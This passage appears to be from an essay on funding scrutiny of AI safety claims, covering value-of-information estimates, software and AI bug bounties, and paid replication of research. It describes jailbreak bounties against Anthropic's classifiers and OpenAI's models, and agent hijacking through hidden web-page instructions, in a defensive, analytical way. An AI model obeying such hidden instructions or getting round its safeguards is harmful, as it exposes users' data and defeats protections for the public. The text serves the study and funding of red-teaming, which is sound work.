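Health economists use similar calculations to decide which medical research to pay for. The most a study can be worth is the value of perfect information, which *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes as depending on the chance that the current decision is wrong and the consequences if it is. In the example, that limit is p × L, or $10 million. A real study reveals less, so *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes this limit from the expected benefit of collecting a particular set of data. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026)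 applies the same distinction to companies' trials of AI, and recommends against a trial that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is another reason to run it.

The table shows how the answer changes in three less favourable situations. All the figures are illustrative, and the fee is $400,000 throughout.

| Situation | Value before the fee | Value after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 million | $1.6 million |
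| Findings almost never change the decision (c = 0.02) | $80,000 | −$320,000 |
| Review arrives halfway through the product's life (c = 0.3, L = $25 million) | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| One in ten sound claims produces a false alarm | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |

When c is near zero, the quality of the reviewer hardly matters. Doubling the detection rate in the second row would raise the review's value to only $160,000. In this example, the review pays for itself only if c is at least 10%. Zhang and Esposito prove the limiting case in a simple model of a firm. If repairs cannot respond to an evaluation's findings, the evaluation loses exactly what it cost. The firm they studied received findings about every two weeks but changed its live product only three times in five months. They could not tell whether it lacked the capacity to make repairs or preferred to release them in batches.

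A low c can mean that the developer is careless, but a very careful developer may already plan to make the repair, in which case the finding also changes nothing. Before paying, a funder can ask the developer to write down which findings would make it delay the release. If the developer can't name any, the funder should look for someone else who would act on the results, such as a large customer or a regulator.

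Timing affects both c and L. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends finishing evaluations early enough to influence decisions. In the third row, half the harm has already happened by the time the review arrives, and the developer is more reluctant to withdraw a product than it would have been to delay one. If the developer has publicly released the model's weights, it cannot recall them, so L for that model may be close to zero. A late review can still be worthwhile if the developer will reuse the same argument for its next model.

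False alarms cost money when people act on them. The last row assumes that half of false alarms lead to a needless $10 million delay. Four claims in five are sound, and the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of those, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million = $400,000. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 40% of sound claims, the review would be worth nothing after its fee.

The formula assumes that the system will be deployed unless someone finds a flaw. A hospital that would otherwise refuse the system gains from a favourable review. For the hospital, p is the chance that the system is safe enough, d is the chance that the review would establish this, and L is the benefit of using it.

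### Ranking claims with rough numbers

For catastrophic risks, p and L are largely guesses. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence a small part of a cybersecurity safety case deserved. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95% confidence in all seven together, one would need about 99.3% confidence in each, which the researchers thought would be extremely hard to justify. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven together would be only about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent, which the researchers doubted.

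However, p is the chance that an argument is flawed, which is usually much larger than the chance of a catastrophe and easier to estimate. Ord and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Both one-in-a-thousand figures are guesses, but ignoring them would mean assuming that the report cannot be wrong.

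*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that imprecise expert estimates are normal in risk management, and unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice. It also considers the worry that a large enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, could justify almost any precaution. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is a reasonable reply to someone who would ignore AI risk altogether, but it does not help a funder choose between two claims when one critic imagines a bigger disaster than the other.

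A funder can often choose without knowing L. Suppose two claims bear on the same catastrophe:

| | p | d | c | p × d × c | Cost of check | Loss at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% | $300,000 | $4 million |
| Claim B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2% | $400,000 | $20 million |

Checking claim A does five times as much good per dollar, whatever L is. The funder also doesn't need to price the catastrophe to know that avoiding it is worth more than $4 million, though avoiding a small chance of one might not be. This method doesn't settle how much to spend on catastrophes compared with smaller, more likely harms, so a funder may have to divide the budget between them by judgement and rank claims within each part.

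There is some evidence that people can usefully rank claims with rough probabilities. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The researchers then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest market odds of replicating and the 12 with the lowest. In the first group 83% replicated, compared with 33% in the second group. They call this difference only suggestive because they repeated so few experiments. Forecasts of a catastrophe can't be scored in time to be useful, but forecasters could bet on whether a review will find a serious flaw and learn the answer within months.

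Such forecasts supply only p. The claim most likely to be wrong may be one nobody relies on, and refuting it would then change nothing. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) includes potential harm among the reasons to spend more on rechecking a finding, and gives the example of a vaccine meant for billions of people.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a scoring rule for developers deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the probability that a doubt is correct to its effect on confidence in the safety case, then divides the sum by the effort of investigating. Adding the two is a weakness because a doubt that is almost certainly correct but makes no difference can still score highly, whereas multiplying them would give it a score of zero. They also advise developers to deal with doubts about the reasoning, and doubts that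 could force a major change to the argument or the system, before using the score. This advice is more useful than the score itself. For example, there is little point in paying someone to recheck the statistics of the hacking trial if a two-day trial could never have supported the claim.

Psychologists have no agreed standard for which studies are worth repeating, and *The process of replication target selection in psychology* recommends that researchers openly record why they chose each one. A funder of AI scrutiny could do the same by writing down p, d, c and L before each review. After twenty or thirty reviews, it could see whether the claims it had thought most doubtful had more flaws, and how often a finding changed anyone's decision.

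## Offering bounties for failures that can be reproduced

A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone a posted price for each valid flaw they report. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and the practice has spread to finding errors in scientific papers. Records from software bounties are the best guide to what a funder would get from a bounty on an AI system.

Suppose a funder wants to test the website filters from the invented hacking case and offers $15,000 to anyone who can get round them. The funder first sets the scope, which defines what hunters (the people who search for flaws) may attack and what counts as success. It might name the current version of the website, list ten requests for hacking advice, and require a single method that gets a full answer to all ten. It should also include the developer's promise not to take action against hunters who follow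 the rules.

The posted reward is usually a maximum, and reviewers decide how much of it to pay for each report. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's main programme, where the top reward in late 2024 was $101,010 and the average payment per flaw was $4,175.

A hunter who finds a method submits a report with the exact steps, so that someone else can repeat the failure. The next step is triage, which means sorting the reports to find the valid ones. At Google, a security engineer tries to reproduce the failure and judges how much harm it could do, which can take a couple of weeks. A panel usually needs another two or three weeks to decide on the reward. Most reports lead to no repair, because the product is working as intended, the harm is trivial, or somebody has already reported the flaw.

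Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Otherwise, a hunter could share the method with five friends and collect six rewards. But the rule also means a hunter can do excellent work and earn nothing because someone else reported the same flaw a day earlier, or because the company's staff already knew about it.

Paying for a report does not fix the flaw. At Google, the security team passes an accepted flaw to the team that makes the product and later verifies the fix. An outside funder can pay the person who finds a flaw but has no power over the developer's engineers. Finally, somebody has to decide what to disclose. The open-source project curl publishes every report after dealing with it, including the worthless ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose flaws without the company's permission, even after the company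 has fixed them.

### How long a hunter keeps looking

A hunter who is in it for the money will keep working while

p × R > w × h,

where p is the chance of earning the reward, R is the reward, w is the value of an hour of the hunter's time and h is the number of hours the search will take. If an hour is worth $75, a 10% chance of $15,000 is worth $1,500, which justifies 20 hours.

Hunters search for less time when they face competition. If there is a 40% chance that somebody else will report the same flaw first, a hunter's 10% chance of being paid falls to 6%, and only 12 hours of searching are worthwhile. A vague reward also shortens the search. A hunter who reads "up to $15,000" and expects about $5,000 will give up after less than seven hours. Doubling the reward to $30,000 would justify 40 hours in the original example, provided that it did not attract so many rivals that the hunter's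 chance of being paid fell.

The formula describes some hunters much better than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who earn a good part of their income from bounties, from people who happen to find a flaw while using a product for something else. The second group needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that changes little. Higher bounties should therefore bring in more of the flaws that take weeks to find, but hardly any more of the flaws that people find by accident.

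### Google's reward rise in 2024

In July 2024 Google substantially raised the rewards in its main programme for the first time since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 separate vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. For comparison they used 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers in two smaller Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change.

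Confirmed vulnerabilities in the main programme rose from 35.4 a month to 48.3, an increase of about 37%, while those in the comparison programmes rose from 14.9 to 16.5. The researchers measured how strongly hunters responded to money by calculating elasticities, which are the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. Serious flaws became 55% more frequent while the average payment for them rose by 230%, an elasticity of 0.24.

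| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| In a product with global impact | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 120% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

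The approximate figures in the last row are calculated from other numbers in the study. They imply that hunters found about six flaws in Google's most important products in the 18 months before the rise and about 20 in the six months after it. This is a large increase, but an elasticity based on so few flaws is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If hunters had found nine in the first period instead of six, the estimate would have been about 4.6. The interval runs from 2 to 32, so the exact size of the response is very uncertain. For exceptional reports, the interval includes values well below 1, which would mean that the number of reports rose by a smaller percentage than the payments did.

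It is also hard to be sure that the money caused the increase. Wang and colleagues fitted trend lines to the months before and after July 2024 and measured the jump between them. For all vulnerabilities, the jump was about ten a month, with an interval from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. For the most important products, it was 2.3 a month and statistically significant. In October 2024 Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products, with its own publicity. When the researchers removed cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in exceptional reports and in flaws in the most important products remained.

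The elasticities have another weakness. Average payments in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though their posted rewards had not changed, presumably because hunters happened to find more valuable flaws or reviewers became more generous. The same could have happened in the main programme. And nobody knows how many flaws there were to find in either period.

Still, the pattern is roughly what the hunter's formula predicts. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive, and experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets. The share of flaws found in Google's ordinary products fell by half. By late 2025 hunters were finding fewer flaws in the most important products, possibly because they had already found the easier ones.

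Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, because it paid more for every flaw, including those researchers would have reported anyway. If the higher rewards brought in all 13 of the extra flaws reported each month, each one cost roughly $11,500, nearly three times the average payment. If Google cared only about the three extra flaws a month in its most important products, they cost nearly $50,000 each. That may well be worth it to Google, but a funder with a small budget would do better to raise rewards only for the failures it most wants to hear about.

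Earlier research had suggested that money matters little. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that this study found a low median elasticity, and that Sridhar and Ng took this to mean hunters work mainly for reasons other than money. This is compatible with Google's results, because Google's elasticity for all flaws was low too, and a median across many ordinary programmes would not show a strong response among the few people who can find the rarest flaws.

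Bounty programmes also tend to turn up fewer flaws as they age. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the discovery rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme produces a third as many discoveries in its sixteenth week as in its first. Later discoveries paid more on average, but the chance of making one fell faster than the reward rose, so hunters moved to newer programmes.

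Maillart and colleagues also found that each hunter can expect to find only a limited number of flaws per programme. This fits an older theory that people find different flaws because they have different skills and habits of thought. Keeping the same 50 hunters for another year may therefore be less useful than recruiting 50 new ones. Discoveries did not decline in every programme, and Twitter's continued at an almost constant rate. If an AI developer releases a new model every few months, each release may also give hunters new flaws to find, though none of these studies tested that.

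### Bounties on AI safeguards

The best-documented AI bounties are for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of questions it should refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of a safeguard that uses separate filters to screen users' questions and the model's answers.

In the first test, Anthropic offered hunters up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that produced detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found none. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

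Anthropic improved the system and then, from 3 to 10 February 2025, invited the public to attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days into the test, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

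Altogether, 13,960 people tried the system. The usual figure of 339 participants counts only those who got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Two features of the test made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and closed the gaps.

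Anthropic paid about $15 for each hour that the 339 participants spent, far less than skilled security researchers could charge. In the first test, the average participant spent 16 hours. For someone whose time was worth $75 an hour, that would make financial sense only if they thought they had at least an 8% chance of winning $15,000. If all 183 participants had been right to think so, about 15 would have succeeded. Many were evidently overconfident, curious or hoping to build a reputation. A funder can benefit from such motives when the target is famous and the challenge is fun, but should not count on them for dull work on an obscure system.

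Anthropic and OpenAI both now run ongoing bounty programmes. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and gives accepted hunters free access to the model. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Both programmes require hunters to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's announcement gives no results from the earlier round, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone won.

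OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI 2026). It covers harmful actions by AI agents, such as an agent leaking its user's private data because of hidden instructions on a web page. Such a hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks go to the private programmes instead.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum that OpenAI pays for ordinary security flaws, which applies to exceptional critical findings. This is over three times its top reward for a biological jailbreak. I would expect this difference from a company that weighs its own losses, because a security flaw can hurt OpenAI directly, while most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. The difference may equally reflect how much work the two kinds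 of flaw take to find.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

When nobody claims a bounty, the developer will be tempted to cite this as evidence that its safeguard works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried. Suppose hunters like those in Anthropic's first test would need, on average, H hours of combined work to find a universal jailbreak. If every hour is equally likely to succeed, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/H).

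- If H is 1,000 hours, the chance is 5%.
- If H is 3,000 hours, the chance is 37%.
- If H is 10,000 hours, the chance is 74%.

The first test was therefore good evidence that such hunters could not easily find a universal jailbreak, but it could not rule out one that took 10,000 hours to find. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily reach that total by employing five people full-time for a year. The calculation also overstates the evidence for the safeguard, because hunters who repeat one another's ideas try fewer distinct approaches than their hours suggest.

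A bounty may go unclaimed even if a flaw exists, because the reward is too low, the rules are too burdensome, or too few people know about the programme. Someone may also have found a flaw and not reported it. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy software flaws for use in attacks can offer many times what companies pay, though only for a few kinds of flaw. If a developer reports an unclaimed bounty without saying how many people tried, for how long and for what reward, readers have almost no basis for interpreting the result. The developer could publish those figures without revealing any dangerous technique.

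A claimed bounty is much clearer evidence, but usually only about one safeguard. In the invented hacking case, a hunter who gets past the filters shows that the filters can fail, but not that the model's advice would help an amateur. Nor could anyone claim a bounty for pointing out that the two-day trial was too short, because that isn't a failure the triage team can reproduce.

The rules that make bounties workable also exclude some of the failures that matter most to a safety case. A hijacking that succeeds 1% of the time would not meet OpenAI's 50% requirement, but if it were attempted in a million sessions, it would succeed in 10,000 of them. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only when there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is sensible for a team that has to fix things, but it excludes flaws with no clear remedy, which are worse for the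 system's safety than flaws an engineer can fix quickly.

Developers could make bounties more informative by including claims in the safety case that a bounty can test. If a developer claims that a skilled person would need more than 500 hours to defeat the filters, a bounty that records participants' hours tests that claim. Reviewers would still have to judge whether 500 hours is enough and whether the rest of the argument follows.

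### curl and the cost of reading reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded it and still leads a small team of maintainers, most of whom do not work on it full-time. In April 2019 the project began a bounty on HackerOne. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards for years, so this was a case of third-party money buying scrutiny of something that almost everybody uses.

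The curl bug bounty worked well at first. Stenberg (2026) reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that by the time the program closed, bug hunters had found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. In most years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities.

During 2025 the share fell below 5%. Some reporters were submitting long, confident and entirely false reports written by AI. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) says that about a fifth of that year's reports were obviously written by AI, and that many others were bad in ways that made it hard to tell whether AI wrote them. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who submit invalid reports, but that hardly deters someone who can open a new account.

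Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If three people spend an hour each, which is a moderate estimate, the cost of finding one real vulnerability depends heavily on how many of the reports are valid. The table uses a rate of $75 an hour for the team's time.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports per valid flaw | Hours of triage per valid flaw | Cost of triage |
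|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | 20 | $1,500 |
| 5% | 20 | 60 | $4,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 | $22,500 |

Even in the good years, triage probably cost more than the average reward. When only 5% of reports were valid, it cost about four times as much, and nobody was paying for it. Some of Stenberg's colleagues could give curl only three hours a week, so a single bad report might use up a third of that time. A funder who offers to pay the rewards but leaves the people whose work is being challenged to read the reports can easily do them more harm than good.

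curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub, the site where it keeps its code. Stenberg hoped that without money there would be less reason to invent flaws. He had considered charging a fee for each report, but thought that handling payments and refunds across borders would be a burden and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. The number of reports dropped sharply. GitHub's reporting system turned out to suit the project badly, however, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) noted in his weekly email that no reporter had questioned the lack of payment.

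Then reports began to arrive faster than ever, and their quality improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), false AI reports had stopped being a problem, and the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. Almost every reporter now used AI, but used it well. Before mid-year, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At three hours per report, triage alone would take over 20 hours a week.

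Better AI tools are a likelier cause of the improvement in curl's reports than the end of its bounty, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The bounty alone doesn't explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne's figures showed that Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had no comparable surge in 2025. Curl's experience does show that a prominent project can receive many good reports without paying for them once AI has made flaws easy to find.

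### Keeping out bad reports without losing good hunters

Other organisations have kept their bounties but made it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list several such rules. Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. GitHub's programme requires a working demonstration, and the Node.js project turns away people with no record of valid reports.

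Oyama and colleagues tested whether a company gains from such rules, using a mathematical model in which expert hunters and criminal attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Hunters join only if they expect to earn enough to justify the effort of searching and the trouble of taking part. Stricter rules therefore drive some hunters away, until competition falls enough to make staying worthwhile for the rest. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules do not affect them. The company then reads fewer reports and pays fewer rewards, but attackers find the flaws first more often.

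In the main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs nothing, the company's total losses rise from 13.1 to 14.3, in the model's arbitrary units. If reading them is expensive (0.8 on the model's scale), losses fall from 20.5 to 17.2. The rules reduce losses only when the reading cost is above 0.21. This threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from an attack, so strict rules are most likely to harm them. A company that keeps adjusting its rewards gains nothing from the rules in this example, since it can discourage hunters more cheaply by paying less.

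The company might not notice the harm. Each remaining hunter succeeds more often, so figures such as the average reward per hunter improve even while attackers find more flaws first.

All the reports in the model come from capable hunters, so it leaves out the spam that the rules are meant to remove. It also assumes that hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND research in which two parties independently found the same flaw less than 1% of the time within 90 days, and about 40% of the time over fourteen years. If the overlap is small, losing hunters helps attackers less.

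Under the model, a rule has certainly helped if it saves more money than the damage from one missed flaw multiplied by the fall in valid serious reports. If a rule saves $40,000 a year and the company receives two fewer of these reports, the rule was worthwhile as long as a missed flaw would do less than $20,000 of damage. Where a missed flaw could do millions of dollars of damage, hardly any rule would save enough on triage to pass this test. A rule that fails may still have done no harm, because attackers may never find the flaws that hunters missed. But failing is a reason to be wary of excluding newcomers from a bounty on a dangerous AI capability merely to save staff time.

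A filter that removes only worthless reports would be better than any of these rules, and some AI bounties can come close to one. In Anthropic's public test, participants held over 300,000 conversations with the system, which a team would have needed years to read. The automatic grader judged whether the system's answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. Automatic grading works when success means getting particular answers to particular questions, but it would not work for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, where someone has to decide whether an agent's action could plausibly cause material harm.

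### More flaws than anyone can repair

Besides triaging reports, curl's maintainers have to write a fix for every real vulnerability, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. By July 2026 they were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports for the month. Stenberg (2026) then announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 at once. One was among the worst in years, and an Anthropic employee had found it with the company's AI scanning service.

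Later that month curl began to handle all but the most serious flaws in public. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an accompanying post that he hoped outsiders would share the work, although attackers would get a little more time to use each flaw before a fixed version came out. On 5 November the scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created a vulnerability. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed.

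By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly all of them without a reward. The paid bounty had taken almost seven years to produce 87. For software like curl, a funder who wants fewer dangerous flaws would now do better to pay maintainers than bug hunters. This may not yet be true for AI safeguards, since OpenAI doubled its reward for a biological jailbreak as recently as July. Before offering a bounty, a funder can check by asking the developer how many reported failures it has yet to fix and how long the last ten fixes took.

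## Paying people to recheck published evidence

Bounties give nobody a reason to confirm that a developer's figures are right, so a funder who wants published evidence rechecked has to pay for the work regardless of the result. The best guide to how this works is the rechecking of research papers, which social scientists and medical funders have arranged on very different terms.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

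Reproduction means running the original analysis again on the original data. A robustness check means trying other reasonable analyses of the same data. Replication means studying the same question with new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines the terms this way, though some organisations call all three "replication".

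The table applies them to two kinds of evidence a developer might use in a safety argument: a score on a set of test tasks, and a survey asking the developer's own researchers how much a model speeds up their work.

| | Evaluation score | Staff survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Mark the model's saved answers again with the original marking code | Recount the original responses |
| Robustness check | Treat refusals differently, or give credit for half-finished tasks | Leave out staff who rarely use the model |
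| Replication | Give the same model new tasks of the same kind | Have an outsider survey the staff again, anonymously |

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model completes 18, fails 42 and refuses to attempt 40. If refusals count as failures, the score is 18%. If the developer leaves them out, the score is 18 out of 60, or 30%. If the developer's safety framework requires extra precautions above 25%, whether they apply depends on how refusals are counted. A checker who only reran the developer's code would not notice this.

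Reproducing an analysis can also miss errors made before the checker receives the data. In the invented hacking trial, somebody might have left two amateurs who broke in with the model's help out of the spreadsheet of results. Rerunning the analysis on that spreadsheet would give exactly the published figures, so the checker would need the original logs to find the mistake.

A replication of the trial would recruit sixty new amateurs, but if it also gave them only two days, it would repeat the original's main weakness. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a study and its replication can share a faulty measure and so agree on a wrong interpretation.

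### The SCORE programme

Tyner and colleagues' paper is part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the American military research agency DARPA began funding in 2019. DARPA wanted software that could rate the credibility of social science, and it needed replications to test it against. In total, 865 researchers took part. They started from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing.

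The replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 of these papers. Of those claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The figure is 49.3% when each paper counts once, regardless of how many of its claims the teams tested. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

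The replication success rate depends heavily on the standard used to judge success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 standards and got rates from 29% to 75%. A funder should therefore agree on a standard with the checker and the developer before the work starts. Otherwise each side can pick the one that suits it afterwards.

SCORE handled disputes about method in a similar way. Each team wrote a design and analysis plan, and an independent editor sent it to reviewers, including an original author if one was willing. The team then registered the plan before collecting data. This let the original authors object to a method before anyone knew the results.

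Other SCORE teams tried cheaper kinds of recheck, but often could not begin because they lacked the data. According to the Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the work, data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the teams looked at. Papers reproduced precisely 77% of the time when their authors had shared both data and code, but only 11% of the time when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. For the robustness checks, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data behind 100 papers, each in their own way. About 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect of nearly the same size.

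The Center for Open Science's share of the money was potentially more than $7.6 million over three years, according to its announcement of the agreement with DARPA, *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019). That is about $46,000 for each of the 164 replicated papers. This estimate is loose because the money also covered choosing the claims and running reproductions, while universities presumably paid for many of the researchers' hours. According to The Conversation's *Major study shows the need to improve how scientists approach early stage*, an older cancer biology project cost $1.5 million and repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. That is $30,000 an experiment, which is in the same range.

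Anyone could apply to join SCORE, and the organisers set out in advance what participants had to do to become co-authors. But a replication went ahead only if a team with the right skills and equipment wanted to do it, and teams started work on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. That was tolerable for a programme designed to cover a broad sample, but a funder who wants one particular claim checked can't rely on a team choosing it.

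SCORE's results also don't show that about half of AI safety evidence would fail to replicate, because SCORE tested only positive findings, in which the original researchers had detected an effect. Safety cases often depend on not finding an effect, as the hacking case does.

Repeating a trial like that at the same size is nearly useless. If the model really doubled an amateur's chance of breaking in, from 10% to 20%, a second trial with thirty people in each group would miss the difference more than 80% of the time, and the developer could announce that its result had replicated. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. At $300 a day per participant, 400 people for two days would cost $240,000, compared with $36,000 for the original sixty. SCORE's replications also tended to be larger than the original studies, with a median sample of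 545 compared with 206.

### Volunteers at the Replication Games

Rechecking existing data costs far less. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, runs the Institute for Replication, which holds events called Replication Games. Volunteers read a paper and its code beforehand, spend a day together reanalysing the data, and then write a short report. The institute says their reward is co-authorship of a paper that combines many of these reports.

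Brodeur decided against assigning papers at random. In *More than just copying*, an interview with the German economics library ZBW, he says he would not understand a paper that used an unfamiliar statistical method. So he puts 50 to 70 people into teams of three to five with similar interests, and offers each team a short list of papers in its field whose data are public. At a typical event, about 65 people recheck about 15 papers. That is a little over four person-days of work per paper, or roughly $2,600 at $75 an hour, not counting preparation and writing.

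Nature published the results of 110 such rechecks alongside SCORE's. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* that more than 85% of the published claims reproduced. Under alternative analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

SCORE's rate of precise reproduction was only 54%. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, points out that Brodeur's papers date from 2022 and 2023, after many journals had begun to require data and code, which probably explains part of the gap. The institute also chooses papers mainly from journals that supply the code, so its sample leaves out most of the papers that would be hardest to reproduce.

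Brodeur and colleagues also report that more experienced teams found the results they checked less robust. These teams may have noticed problems that beginners missed, or chosen more demanding tests. Either way, a funder who hires the cheapest checkers should expect more favourable reports.

Relying on volunteers causes its own problems. In *Replication Games*, Lehmann (2026) describes attending an event where one of his four teammates was very well prepared, one was unprepared, one had joined too late to prepare, and one did not turn up. Halfway through the day, they learned that a nearby team had the same paper and had changed the analysis in the same way. Lehmann blames the incentives, because strangers who may never meet again do unpaid work and share any credit. The teams were meant to overcome the free-riding that public goods theory predicts, but it occurred within them too. Derek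 Mikola, who helps to run the events, confirmed much of the account and added that the institute screens papers for usable data and code but not for influence.

That last point matters to anyone who chooses claims by the value of checking them. The institute's method produces a lot of information about papers that are easy to check. An AI funder who copied it would recheck many public benchmark scores but few of the confidential trials on which release decisions depend.

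### The ERROR project

ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), at the University of Bern, hires individual experts to look for mistakes in influential papers. The psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues launched it in February 2024. It has 250,000 Swiss francs in funding for four years, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*.

Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a project that pays reviewers up to 1,000 francs (about $1,160) to check a paper's code, statistics and citations, whatever the outcome. Reviewers also get a bonus for finding errors, which increases with how serious the errors are, up to 2,500 francs for errors that warrant something like a retraction. The paper's author gets 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project's staff judge how serious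 an error is.

Most ERROR reviewers are paid mainly for their time, although the organisers compare the programme to a bug bounty. If one paper in ten deserved the maximum bonus, the bonus would add only 250 francs to a reviewer's expected earnings. Still, it gives reviewers some reason to keep looking for errors after the first hour.

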